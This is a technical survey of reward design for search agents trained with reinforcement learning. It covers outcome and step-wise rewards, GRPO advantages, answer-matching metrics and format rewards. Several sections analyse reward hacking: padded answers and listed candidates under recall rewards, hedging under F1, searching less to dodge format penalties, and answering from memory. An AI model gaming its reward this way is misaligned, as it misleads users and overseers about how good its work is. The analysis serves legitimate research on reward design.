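# Reward design for search agents trained by reinforcement learning: outcome rewards, step-wise rewards and how they are gamed

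## How a search agent is trained by reinforcement learning

A search agent is a language model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. It writes a query, reads the results, searches again if it needs more information, and then gives its answer. Older retrieval-augmented generation systems usually search once and answer from the results. A search agent can base its next query on what it has just read, which matters when one part of a question can't be looked up until another part has been answered.

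Reinforcement learning is one way to train a search agent. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two older methods: prompts that prescribe a fixed routine of searching and reflecting, and supervised training on recorded examples of good searches. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples, which are hard to collect in bulk, but someone has to write the reward, and much of the difficulty is now in writing it well.

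The standard recipe comes from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025). Later papers tend to change one part of it, often the reward, and report the effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, still uses the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent as its baseline.

### One question, two searches

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the final answer. Jin and colleagues print several rollouts from an agent they built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One begins with the question of where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. This is a two-hop question because the agent must identify the company before it can look up the location.

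The agent first writes that it needs to find the distributor, then writes a query between search tags. When the closing tag appears, the surrounding program stops the generation, sends the query to the retriever and pastes the results into the text. One result is the Wikipedia article on "Revenge", a mixtape that Empire Distribution released in May 2017. The agent names Empire Distribution as the company and searches for its location. The retrieved passage gives its headquarters as San Francisco, California. The agent writes that between answer tags, and the rollout ends. The answer matches the reference, so the reward is 1.

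A turn consists of one round of reasoning, one search call and the documents returned. This rollout has two turns and an answer. In the first turn, the agent relied on an article about the mixtape, although the question was about the single. It treated the two as the same and answered correctly, so the reward would have been 1 whether that step was sound or lucky.

The prompt instructs the agent to reason whenever it gets new information and to search any number of times, but the program allows only four actions. If the agent produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a fixed sentence telling it to rethink and counts the mistake as one of the four actions.

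### Masking the retrieved text

A finished rollout contains both text the agent wrote and text the retriever inserted. Training normally adjusts the probability of every token, but Jin and colleagues compute the loss (the quantity that training minimises) only over tokens the agent generated, which they mark with a 1, and exclude retrieved tokens, which they mark with a 0.

Without this mask, the successful rollout above would train the model to write the Wikipedia article on Empire Distribution, and a failed rollout would train it to avoid the wording of the articles it retrieved, neither of which has much to do with searching well. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that retrieved text comes from outside the model's own distribution, so earlier work masks it to keep the optimisation stable. The masked passages stay in the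 context, so the agent's next words still depend on them.

When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the 7B base model's average score over seven question sets fell from 0.431 to 0.343, with losses on all seven. The 3B base model's average fell from 0.303 to 0.262. They describe the masked version as consistently better, which slightly overstates the 3B result, since the unmasked agent did a little better on two of the seven sets. Masking has become normal practice. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026), for instance, adopts it directly from Search-R1.

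### From a reward to an update

The algorithm bases each update on an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt turned out than some baseline, rather than on the reward alone. A positive advantage makes the tokens it applies to more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Search-R1's default algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second model, the value function or critic, to predict how much reward will follow from any point in a rollout. The advantage reflects how much better the result was than the prediction. A clipping rule from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the incentive to change the agent a lot in one update. The critic is typically about as large as the agent, and it is hard to train accurately at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

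Those two drawbacks are the reasons that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives for introducing group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For each question the agent produces a group of rollouts, and the group supplies the baseline. The advantage of rollout *i*, with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

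Suppose the agent tries the "Revenge" question four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with *n* − 1 in the denominator, gets 1.5 and −0.5.) GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token the agent wrote in it. In the right rollout, the query about the distributor, the query about the location and the answer all get 1.73.

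For right-or-wrong rewards the formula has a simple consequence, which *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) works out: the advantage of a right rollout is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of right ones. For a group of four:

| Right rollouts in the group | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
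| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none in the group |

A rare success therefore gets the largest push. If the rare success was a lucky guess, the guess gets it.

Jin and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO and found that GRPO learned faster but was less stable. Its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO's remained stable. Neither algorithm had clearly better final scores overall. PPO scored much higher with the 7B base model (0.431 against 0.350), but GRPO scored about 0.01 higher in the other three comparisons. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant approach for agents of this kind.

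### Groups without signal

The first and last rows of the table show a practical problem. When all rollouts in a group have the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations set the advantage to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then contributes no gradient. The only remaining gradient comes from the KL term, if the designer included one, which penalizes drifting away from the original model and is unrelated to the question.

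How often this happens depends on how hard the questions are. If the agent gets a question right with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, a group of $G$ attempts has uniform rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of five, the size in Search-R1, this probability is 6% for a question the agent solves half the time and 59% for one it solves a tenth of the time. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of the logged groups gave no gradient in one run with groups of four and a single random seed. In search agents, Wang and colleagues found this problem, which they call "advantage collapse", in a substantial share of training iterations, especially with smaller models.

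Larger groups help but require more rollouts. Some designers filter the questions instead. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) runs a trial before training and drops every question that the agent always or never solves. Lin and colleagues describe DAPO, a GRPO variant that filters questions this way during training. Filtering saves computation but removes the hardest questions from the training set, including some that the agent may have needed only one better query to solve.

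### The usual corpus and question sets

Most of the experiments share a setup, largely because Search-R1 made it convenient. The agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into chunks of about 100 words, rather than the live web. A dense retriever, usually a model called E5, turns the query and the chunks into vectors and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. Using a fixed corpus keeps runs comparable, but the corpus lacks the evidence needed for some questions.

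Search-R1 returns three passages per query. Jin and colleagues also tried one and five, and both did worse. The researchers suspect that one passage misses too much evidence and that five add too much noise. The cap on searching stays near four, with three search turns in *R$^2$-Searcher* (2026) and five turns in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026). Agents often stop well short of the cap. In the comparisons in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), agents following the Search-R1 method averaged 1.7 to 3 searches per question.

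The questions come from a small set of public datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) and PopQA contain general questions that often need a single lookup. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle contain multi-hop questions like the one about "Revenge". Search-R1 trains on NQ and HotpotQA together and uses the other sets, along with TriviaQA, to test whether the skill carries over. Its results come from small open models (3, 7 or 14 billion parameters) answering encyclopedia questions, and may not hold for much larger agents on the open web.

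### One number for several decisions

Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A program assigns 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. That one number is the feedback for several earlier decisions, including what to search for, which passage to rely on and when to stop. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which turns to reinforce for the result. GRPO with an outcome reward does little to solve it, because all turns in a rollout share one advantage.

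Two more of the printed rollouts show what can go wrong. In one, the question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a fragrance called Curious. The agent identifies Britney Spears with its first search and finds McComb, Mississippi, with its second. It then searches for the location of McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues read this third search as self-verification, and it may be, but GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as the two that found the answer. The other question asks for the title of Weezer's debut album. The agent's only search returns a passage saying that the self-titled album is often called "The Blue Album". The agent repeats this in its reasoning but answers "Weezer". The reference answer is "The Blue Album", so the reward is 0, and the query gets no credit even though it retrieved the right answer.

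Deng and colleagues measured how often rollouts that end in a wrong answer begin with a good search. They trained a 3B model on NQ and counted the first search in a wrong rollout as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a right rollout had. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts began with a correct search. The test is a proxy, because a right rollout may have retrieved something useless and answered from memory. Step 140 also falls in the phase where their training run was breaking down. Even so, the result suggests that a wrong answer is poor evidence of a bad first search.

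One defence of the outcome reward is that its errors should average out over thousands of questions, because good queries should turn up more often in right rollouts than in wrong ones. The errors can also cancel within one group. If all four rollouts on the "Revenge" question open with the same query, that query receives 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which sums to zero, though exactly so only if the rollouts are equally long. Deng and colleagues found that the cancellation was less complete in practice. Wrong rollouts that resembled right ones lowered the probability of the right ones too, until training collapsed. They kept the outcome reward but added a term that stops this decline, and they report that outcome rewards suffice once training is stable. Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and reward each turn.

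A reward for an individual turn is called a step-wise reward, or process reward. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version for mathematics, a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Applied to search, this would let a good query be rewarded even in a rollout that fails, but it would also give the agent something new to maximise. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.05 for a desirable kind of search, and all four attempts at a question fail, one of them with the bonus. The rewards are 0.05, 0, 0 and 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the bonus has no effect, and the advantage is 1.73 again, as large as for a right answer. This is a calculation, not an observation of a trained agent. Without the bonus, the group would have given no training signal, so the bonus is the only thing the reward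 reinforces on this question.

Agents can earn rewards in unintended ways, including shortcuts and reward hacking. A shortcut earns the reward without the behaviour the reward was meant to teach. For example, if the aim was to teach searching, an agent takes a shortcut when it correctly recalls where Empire Distribution has its offices instead of searching. Reward hacking is learning to raise the reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) repeats the textbook example of a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Some definitions are stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for example, requires that the trained agent do worse on the true objective than the agent it started from.

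Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. They prove that, when every possible randomised behaviour is allowed, a pair is unhackable only if one function is constant or both rank all behaviours alike. Useful step-wise rewards hardly ever meet that condition, so nearly all of them are hackable in theory. Only experiments can show whether training actually leads to the bad behaviour, and the results vary a good deal with what is rewarded.

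## Rewards for matching the reference answer

Each question in the usual training sets comes with a short reference answer, such as "San Francisco" for the question about "Revenge". Outcome rewards have compared the agent's answer with this reference in several ways, from exact string matching to grading by a second language model, and the choice affects how the agent learns to phrase its answers.

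### How the comparisons work

Exact match is the strictest comparison. A program normalises both strings, for instance by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation, and then checks whether they are identical. Some questions have several accepted references. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) therefore defines the reward for an answer $a$ and a set of references $\mathcal{A}$ as

$$R_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,\mathcal{A}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Normalized}(a) = \mathrm{Normalized}(a^*) \text{ for some } a^* \in \mathcal{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

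Normalisation makes "paris." equal to "Paris", but it doesn't help with differences in wording. That is why "Weezer" didn't match "The Blue Album", although both are names for the same album. The answer would have received a reward of 1 if the dataset had listed "Weezer" as a second reference.

Cover match gives a reward of 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. It accepts "Paris, France" for "Paris", whatever other text the agent adds. If the program compares characters, it also accepts "I don't know" when the reference is "no", because "know" contains "no".

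Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. With a one-word reference it gives the same result as cover match on whole words, and with longer references it gives partial credit. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

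where $IN$ is the number of shared words, $PN$ the number of words in the answer and $RN$ the number in the reference. When a question has several references, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, take the highest F1 among them.

A model judge is another language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to evaluate its agents this way. The judge is instructed in its prompt to accept an answer that "fully aligns with the meaning and key information" of the reference.

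The table scores three answers to a question whose reference is "Paris":

| Answer | Exact match | Cover match | Word recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, France | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Paris, London, Rome, Madrid, Berlin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

A good judge would accept the first two answers and reject the list, but a judge's verdict depends on its model and prompt. F1 is the only string measure here that gives all three answers different scores. However, it measures only word overlap, so "Paris, Texas" and "not Paris" also get 0.67.

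These measures can disagree widely. Song and colleagues evaluated IRCoT, an older method that prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and retrieval, on 2WikiMultihopQA. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, 49.2% contained the reference, but the judge accepted only 11.4%. The system wasn't trained on cover match, so this isn't reward hacking, but an agent that was trained on it would have no incentive to avoid answers that contain the reference and still fail the judge.

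### Hedging under F1

Suppose an agent's searches have narrowed the answer to two single words, each equally likely to be right. Under an F1 reward, naming one word earns 0.5 on average, because it scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Naming both always earns 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, because one of the two words matches, so the agent gets a higher average reward by naming both. Under exact match, naming one word still earns 0.5 on average, but naming both earns 0.

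Naming two candidates can earn more than naming one even when they aren't equally likely. If the more likely one has probability $p$ and the other has probability $q$, naming both earns $\tfrac{2}{3}(p+q)$ on average and naming only the more likely one earns $p$, so naming both is better when $q$ is more than half of $p$. With a 60% candidate and a 40% candidate, an agent earns 0.67 on average by naming both and 0.6 by naming only the first. With five equally likely candidates, a single guess earns 0.2 on average and the full list earns 0.33.

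GRPO would pass this preference on to the agent. Suppose that, in a group of four rollouts on the question with two candidates, one names the right answer, one names the wrong answer, and two name both. The rewards are 1, 0, 0.67 and 0.67, which give advantages of 1.15, −1.61, 0.23 and 0.23. The right guess has the largest advantage, but the advantages of the two single guesses sum to −0.46, while those of the two hedged answers sum to +0.46.

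This is a calculation, not an observation of a trained agent. Evaluating with exact match would penalize some of the hedging, because a hedged answer would score 0. *MemSearcher* (2025), for example, trains with F1 and evaluates with exact match. But a low exact-match score would not distinguish hedging from simply being wrong.

### Exact match in Search-R1

In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues used exact match as the reward. They added no reward for correct formatting because their trained agents already used the required tags. They also chose not to train a reward model, because it would require extra resources and large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

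The fifth version of the Search-R1 paper reports average improvements over ordinary retrieval-augmented generation of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model. These are relative gains in average exact match across the seven question sets, from 0.304 to 0.431 for the 7B model and from 0.270 to 0.325 for the 3B model. Both figures are for the better of two variants at that size, which was the base model at 7B and the instruction-tuned model (also trained by its developer to follow instructions) at 3B. The instruction-tuned 7B model gained 27%, and the 3B base model gained 12%.

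Jin and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search engine, which is a better test of what searching contributed. The 7B base model averaged 0.276 without search and 0.431 with it. It also searched more as training went on, although it was not rewarded for searching. For a model of this size, an exact-match reward was enough to teach useful searching.

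The 3B base model did less well. Its average rose from 0.229 without search to 0.303 with it, but much of that gain came from general questions. On Bamboogle's 125 multi-hop questions, its score fell from 0.224 without search to 0.088 with it, or from 28 right answers to 11. On MuSiQue, it fell from 0.055 to 0.049. One possible reason is that a weak model gets very few exact matches on hard questions, so it has few successes to learn from.

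### F1 as an alternative

F1 gives partial credit for near misses. It also takes many values, so fewer groups of rollouts get identical rewards, which provide no training signal. *R-Search* (2025) uses F1 as a "moderately strict" measure, and *ReSearch* (2025) combines it with a format check.

Song and colleagues compared exact match, cover match and F1 as rewards for R1-Searcher and adopted F1 for the final agent. The comparison also changed the scale of the reward, because exact match and cover match gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while F1 ran from 0 to 1. R1-Searcher also deducts 2 for bad formatting. If that deduction was the same in all three runs, it equalled the difference between a right and a wrong answer under exact match, but was twice that difference under F1.

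The evaluation may also have favoured F1. Song and colleagues scored their agents with cover match and a judge. An answer that names two candidates passes cover match if either is right, and training on F1 encourages such answers while training on exact match discourages them. The comparison is a reason to try F1, but it doesn't establish that training on F1 makes agents search better.

*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains agents with a language model in place of a search engine, gives a different reason for choosing F1. In preliminary experiments with a reward that the paper calls exact match, the agent wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Exact match as defined above can't reward this, because any extra word makes the answer wrong. The behaviour fits cover match much better, so the paper may be using the name loosely. F1 would reduce such padding in either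 case, because a 20-word answer that contains the correct one-word answer scores only 2 / 21, or about 0.10.

Exact match is no use for questions that need a paragraph or more. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used F1 plus a format reward to train agents on ASQA, a set of questions with long answers. With GRPO, their 7B agent reached an F1 of 0.504 on ASQA, against 0.437 for a model trained without search. On ELI5, a long-answer set not used in training, the agent scored 0.275 and the model without search scored 0.280. The 3B and 14B agents also improved on ASQA but not on ELI5. Because F1 was both the reward and the test, the ASQA gain could reflect better answers or only wording closer to the references.

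*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes another failure of F1, in which training collapsed because Search-R1 agents stopped giving answers. The researchers tracked accuracy on all questions, accuracy on answered questions and the share of questions answered, and concluded that the main failure was avoiding answers rather than getting them wrong. They attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning 0, which leads the agent to drift towards the simpler behaviour of not answering.

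That explanation is incomplete. A guess might share a word with the reference, so under F1 it is never worse than not answering and usually a little better. Something in the training process must have pushed the agent away from guessing. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for skipping the search and 0.1 for skipping the answer stabilised training, though this result comes from a single study. Exact match also gives 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one, and a later section covers how this affects an agent's willingness to decline a question.

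### Padding and lists in MASKSEARCH

*MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest published case of search agents exploiting an answer reward. Its method first trains a model to search for words blanked out of Wikipedia passages, then trains it on questions. Half of the reward depends on format and half on the answer. The researchers tried three versions of the answer half on a 7B Qwen model.

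The first version rewarded word recall. The model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant text to its answers, since extra words can raise recall but never lower it. Its responses became much longer, and its score from a model judge fell well below those of the other versions.

The second version subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R_a = \mathrm{recall} - 0.2 \times \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2 \frac{\text{answer length}}{8 \times \text{reference length}},\, 0\right),\, 4\right)$$

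The answers became much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the model now listed candidate answers within the length still allowed. It could do this because the penalty is zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference. The penalty then grows by 0.2 each time the length doubles, up to a maximum of 0.8 when the answer is 128 times as long.

If length is counted in words and the reference is "Paris", a list of eight cities that includes Paris gets the full score of 1. A list of 16 gets 0.8. An answer of several thousand words still gets 0.2 if it includes "Paris", whereas a short wrong answer gets 0. An unsure agent therefore scores best by listing candidates. A lower threshold would have limited full marks to shorter lists, but it would also have penalized correct answers that were wordier than the reference.

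The third version used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge to compare the answer with the reference and give a reward of 0 or 1. Training was stable, and the resulting agent scored 34.71 and 19.48 points higher than the agents trained with the other two rewards. Wu and colleagues used the judge for the rest of their work.

Those margins come from a development set graded by a 72B Qwen model, so the third agent was trained on much the same measure used to compare the agents. Some of its lead may come from learning what this judge accepts. The padding is better established because it also shows up in response length, which can be measured without a judge. The evidence for listing is weaker, because Wu and colleagues report observing it but don't say how often it happened.

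They later reported their main results in word recall, the measure that their first agent had exploited. The final agents were trained on the judge's verdicts, so they had no incentive to pad their answers, but recall scores aren't comparable with exact-match scores. Their own 7B version of Search-R1 scores 70.59 for recall on HotpotQA, while the original paper reports an exact match of 43.3% for the 7B base agent. Differences in training also contribute to that gap.

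### What a judge can miss

Unlike a word-overlap score, a judge can recognise that "NYC" and "New York City" mean the same thing. But it is usually given only the question, the reference and the final answer, so its score can't reflect whether the agent found the answer in a retrieved passage, remembered it or guessed it. To assess the searches, a judge also has to be given the individual steps, a method that a later section covers.

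Mistakes in the reference also affect a judge's decisions. If the judge follows the instruction to compare meanings, it may reject "Weezer" for "The Blue Album", just as exact match did. If it relies on its own knowledge instead, it may accept "Weezer", but also answers that the reference was meant to rule out.

The judge may also reward hedging, because the prompt that Song and colleagues used has no rule for an answer that names several candidates. A strict judge would reject "Paris or Lyon", but a lenient one could accept it because it includes the right city. Over thousands of training questions, an agent will find the kinds of answer its judge accepts, and reinforcement learning will make them more common. Wu and colleagues don't report this happening in their experiment. Checking for it would require a second judge from a different model family, or people, to grade a sample of the agent's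 answers.

Grading with a model also takes a lot of compute. In MASKSEARCH, a 72B model graded the answers of a 7B agent, and training needs many attempts at every question. String comparison takes far less compute, which helps explain why exact match and F1 remain common for questions with short answers.

### Rewards for correct formatting

A search agent that puts its query between the wrong tags gets no search results, and one that misplaces its answer gets no credit. Many designers therefore reward correct formatting as well. Jin and colleagues tested this in their empirical study by adding a weight $\lambda$ to Search-R1's exact-match reward:

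| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

The 12 comparisons covered three model sizes, base and instruction-tuned models, and both PPO and GRPO. Small base models gained the most. With PPO, the 3B base model's average rose from 0.303 to 0.389, and its score on Bamboogle rose from 0.088 to 0.323. Much of this model's trouble with multi-hop questions under exact match therefore seems to have come from formatting. The 7B base model gained a lot with GRPO (0.350 to 0.420) but almost nothing with PPO (0.431 to 0.434).

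In Jin and colleagues' experiments, adding a format reward raised the average in eight comparisons and lowered it in four: both runs with the instruction-tuned 7B model, the instruction-tuned 3B model with GRPO, and the 14B base model with PPO. Jin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the format reward consistently improves performance, especially for base models. They also tried four values of $\lambda$ and kept the best for each model size, while the runs without a format reward had no equivalent setting to tune.

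The weight $\lambda$ determines how the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer compares with that for a badly formatted right one. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the wrong answer earns 0.2 and the right one 0.8. At 0.5 they earn the same, and at 0.8 the wrong answer earns 0.8 and the right one 0.2. When Jin and colleagues tested the 7B base model, larger weights made the training reward rise faster, but the largest gave worse final scores, which they attribute to overfitting to the format. Rising training reward is a poor sign of progress here, since at $\lambda = 0.8$ an agent that formats everything correctly but gets every question wrong still averages 0.8.

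The published format check requires the agent to reason before each search or answer, close its tags and write nothing outside them, but it doesn't require a search. An agent that reasons briefly and guesses can therefore earn the full format reward. Searching makes the agent more likely to lose that reward, because every search is another chance to misplace a tag. If each search or answer had a 5% chance of a format error, an immediate answer would pass the check 95% of the time, and an answer after four searches would pass 77% of the time.

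Other designs give formatting less weight relative to the answer. *MemSearcher* gives 0 for bad formatting, 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer with an F1 of zero, and the F1 score itself for any correctly formatted answer that shares a word with the reference. An answer with a very low F1 can therefore earn less than one with an F1 of zero. If the reference is "Paris", a 20-word answer that includes it earns 0.095, slightly less than the 0.1 for answering "London". The difference is tiny and happens to discourage padding.

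### A temporary drop in searching

Zhou and colleagues saw their agent, MEM1, cut back on searching, possibly because of format errors. MEM1 is a 7B base model trained with PPO. It answers two questions at once and keeps a running summary in place of older search results. It earned one point for each exact match. There was no separate format reward, but a rollout with mismatched tags scored 0.

For the first 50 training steps, only about 55% of the agent's actions were valid. Its formatting then improved, and the reward rose with it. Around step 150, the number of valid searches fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to search less because this gave it fewer chances to break the format, so it could increase its reward without finding more information. After step 200, the agent began searching more again, and the reward rose faster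 than before.

The explanation for the measured drop in searches is an interpretation of the training curves. The agent might also have stopped making searches that weren't helping. Repeating the training with a program that automatically repairs broken tags could test the explanation. If searches still fell around step 150, format errors couldn't be the cause.

In another run, Zhou and colleagues ended the turn and deducted a point whenever the agent used the tags incorrectly. Training converged faster, but the final agent averaged 0.466 exact matches out of a possible two, against 0.709 without the penalty. Its contexts were shorter, peaking at 515 tokens on average instead of 640. They suspect that the agent learned from the penalty to write short, valid output before it had explored better ways of reasoning.

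For MEM1, this conflicts only slightly with the gains that Jin and colleagues found, because MEM1 combines a 7B base model with PPO, and their format reward added only 0.003 with that combination. Jin and colleagues also gave a bonus for good formatting and let the rollout continue, whereas Zhou and colleagues imposed a penalty and cut the turn short. An agent that loses a point and its turn for a misplaced tag has more reason to avoid long searches than one that only misses a bonus of 0.4.

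## Correct answers without the intended search

Under an outcome reward, two rollouts that end in the same answer get the same reward however they got there. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the "Revenge" question. In one it searches twice and finds San Francisco. In another it doesn't search, but remembers San Francisco from its pretraining text. The other two end in wrong answers. GRPO gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the update reinforces skipping the search as strongly as the two searches.

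Answering correctly without searching isn't always a fault. If the agent's memory is nearly always right about some kind of question, a search only adds delay. The outcome reward favours searching when the agent's chance of being right after searching, $s$, is larger than its chance of being right from memory, $m$, and favours neither when they are equal. This is sensible for the questions the agent was trained on.

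This becomes a problem when the agent moves to questions it can't answer from memory. The usual training sets draw on Wikipedia, and language models are trained on large amounts of Wikipedia text before reinforcement learning begins, so $m$ is often well above zero, as Jin and colleagues found with the agents they trained without a search engine. For last week's news or a company's internal files, $m$ is close to zero and the agent has to rely on its searches. It learns very little about how to do that from training questions it can answer equally well from memory or by searching.

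### Questions with missing evidence

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* gives the most direct count of rewards that agents earned without the intended evidence. The researchers took 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA and looked for each question's gold documents in the usual 2018 Wikipedia corpus. The corpus lacked gold evidence for 3,321 questions (37%). The researchers trained an 8B Qwen model on all 9,000 questions, using the Search-R1 method with eight rollouts per question.

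The agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly in at least one of eight rollouts. Of these, 866 questions changed the model because the agent gave both right and wrong answers to them. They make up about 10% of the training set. The agent got the other 831 right in all eight rollouts, which gives no training signal. The remaining 1,624 questions also gave no signal because the agent failed every rollout, as one would expect if it couldn't find the evidence.

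In those 866 groups, the correct rollouts had no more access to the missing documents than the wrong ones did. When only one of the eight rollouts was correct, its advantage was √7, or about 2.65, the largest that a group of eight can produce with this reward. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 such groups, so the problem isn't limited to Search-R1.

The researchers call these questions "inherently unanswerable" with the old corpus and suggest that the right answers came largely from memory. But some of the 1,697 successes may have come from good searches, because annotators mark the documents that support a question, not every passage in Wikipedia that states the same fact. If the article on Empire Distribution were missing, an article on one of its artists might still mention San Francisco.

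Others may have been lucky guesses. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA include questions with only two plausible answers, such as which of two films came out first. An agent that guesses at random on such a question has a 99% chance of producing a mixed group of right and wrong answers in eight attempts. Researchers could help separate the cases by checking whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and by asking the same questions with the search engine switched off.

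### Repairing the corpus

The researchers then added the missing documents to the corpus and trained again. When tested on the repaired corpus, agents trained on it scored 2 to 6 points higher in exact match than those trained on the old one. For Search-R1, the average rose from 43.7 to 49.5. The benefit was smaller when agents were tested on the old corpus, ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.1. The repair also changed which training method performed best, as discussed in the later section on controlled comparisons.

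Most of Search-R1's gain came from the three datasets whose documents the researchers had restored. Its score rose by about 10 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 7 each on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but by only 0.2 on PopQA. Both agents could retrieve the restored documents during this test, so the difference must come from training.

The repair may have helped by removing misleading rewards or by turning 3,321 wasted questions into useful practice. To check, the researchers dropped those questions and trained on the rest with each corpus. The choice of corpus now changed the average by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, which suggests that the missing documents caused the earlier gap.

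The scores from this experiment also suggest that both explanations are partly right. When trained without the 3,321 questions, the Search-R1 agent scored about 46 on the repaired corpus, whichever corpus it had trained on. That is more than 2 points better than training on all 9,000 questions with the old corpus, despite having 37% fewer questions. The other three methods also improved without these questions, so the questions seem to have done some harm as well as wasting computation. Supplying the evidence for them raised Search-R1's score by roughly another 3.5 points. These estimates are rough, because changes in batch size alone moved the same agent's score by up to 6 points.

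Three of the four methods produced agents that searched less after training on the old corpus than after training on the repaired one. The Search-R1 agent, trained with a pure outcome reward, searched more, averaging 2.2 searches per question against 1.7. The missing evidence in the old corpus therefore made this agent worse without making it search less.

### Memory in larger agents

Much larger models can also answer search questions from memory, as small models do with Wikipedia questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines them on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions meant to require long searches. With all tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions. This figure counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, which makes a lucky guess more likely to count.

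Models with similar scores when using tools can differ widely in how much they answer from memory. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, for a total of 73.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points, for a total of 69.8. Judged by totals alone, MiniMax is the slightly better search agent, although searching contributed much more to DeepSeek's score.

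The researchers also ran the agents on a fixed set of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answer. The search engine still worked, but it returned only irrelevant or misleading pages. Across six models, the average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the models had no tools. The researchers think a robust agent would have kept its plausible answer when the search found no support. That is debatable, because an agent that found nothing and declined to answer would also score zero, and many users would prefer that to an unsupported guess.

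In the search records, more than half of the queries used key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When an agent did retrieve supporting evidence, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Forming a hypothesis and then checking it is a reasonable way to search, and people do it too, but it works poorly when the agent starts without a good hypothesis.

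To test such cases, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with tools were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed similar effort for both sets, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. The tested models were finished commercial and open models with different training histories, so the drop can't be attributed to outcome rewards. But it does show how much a score on familiar questions can overstate what an agent can find by searching.

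### Skipped, repeated and invalid searches

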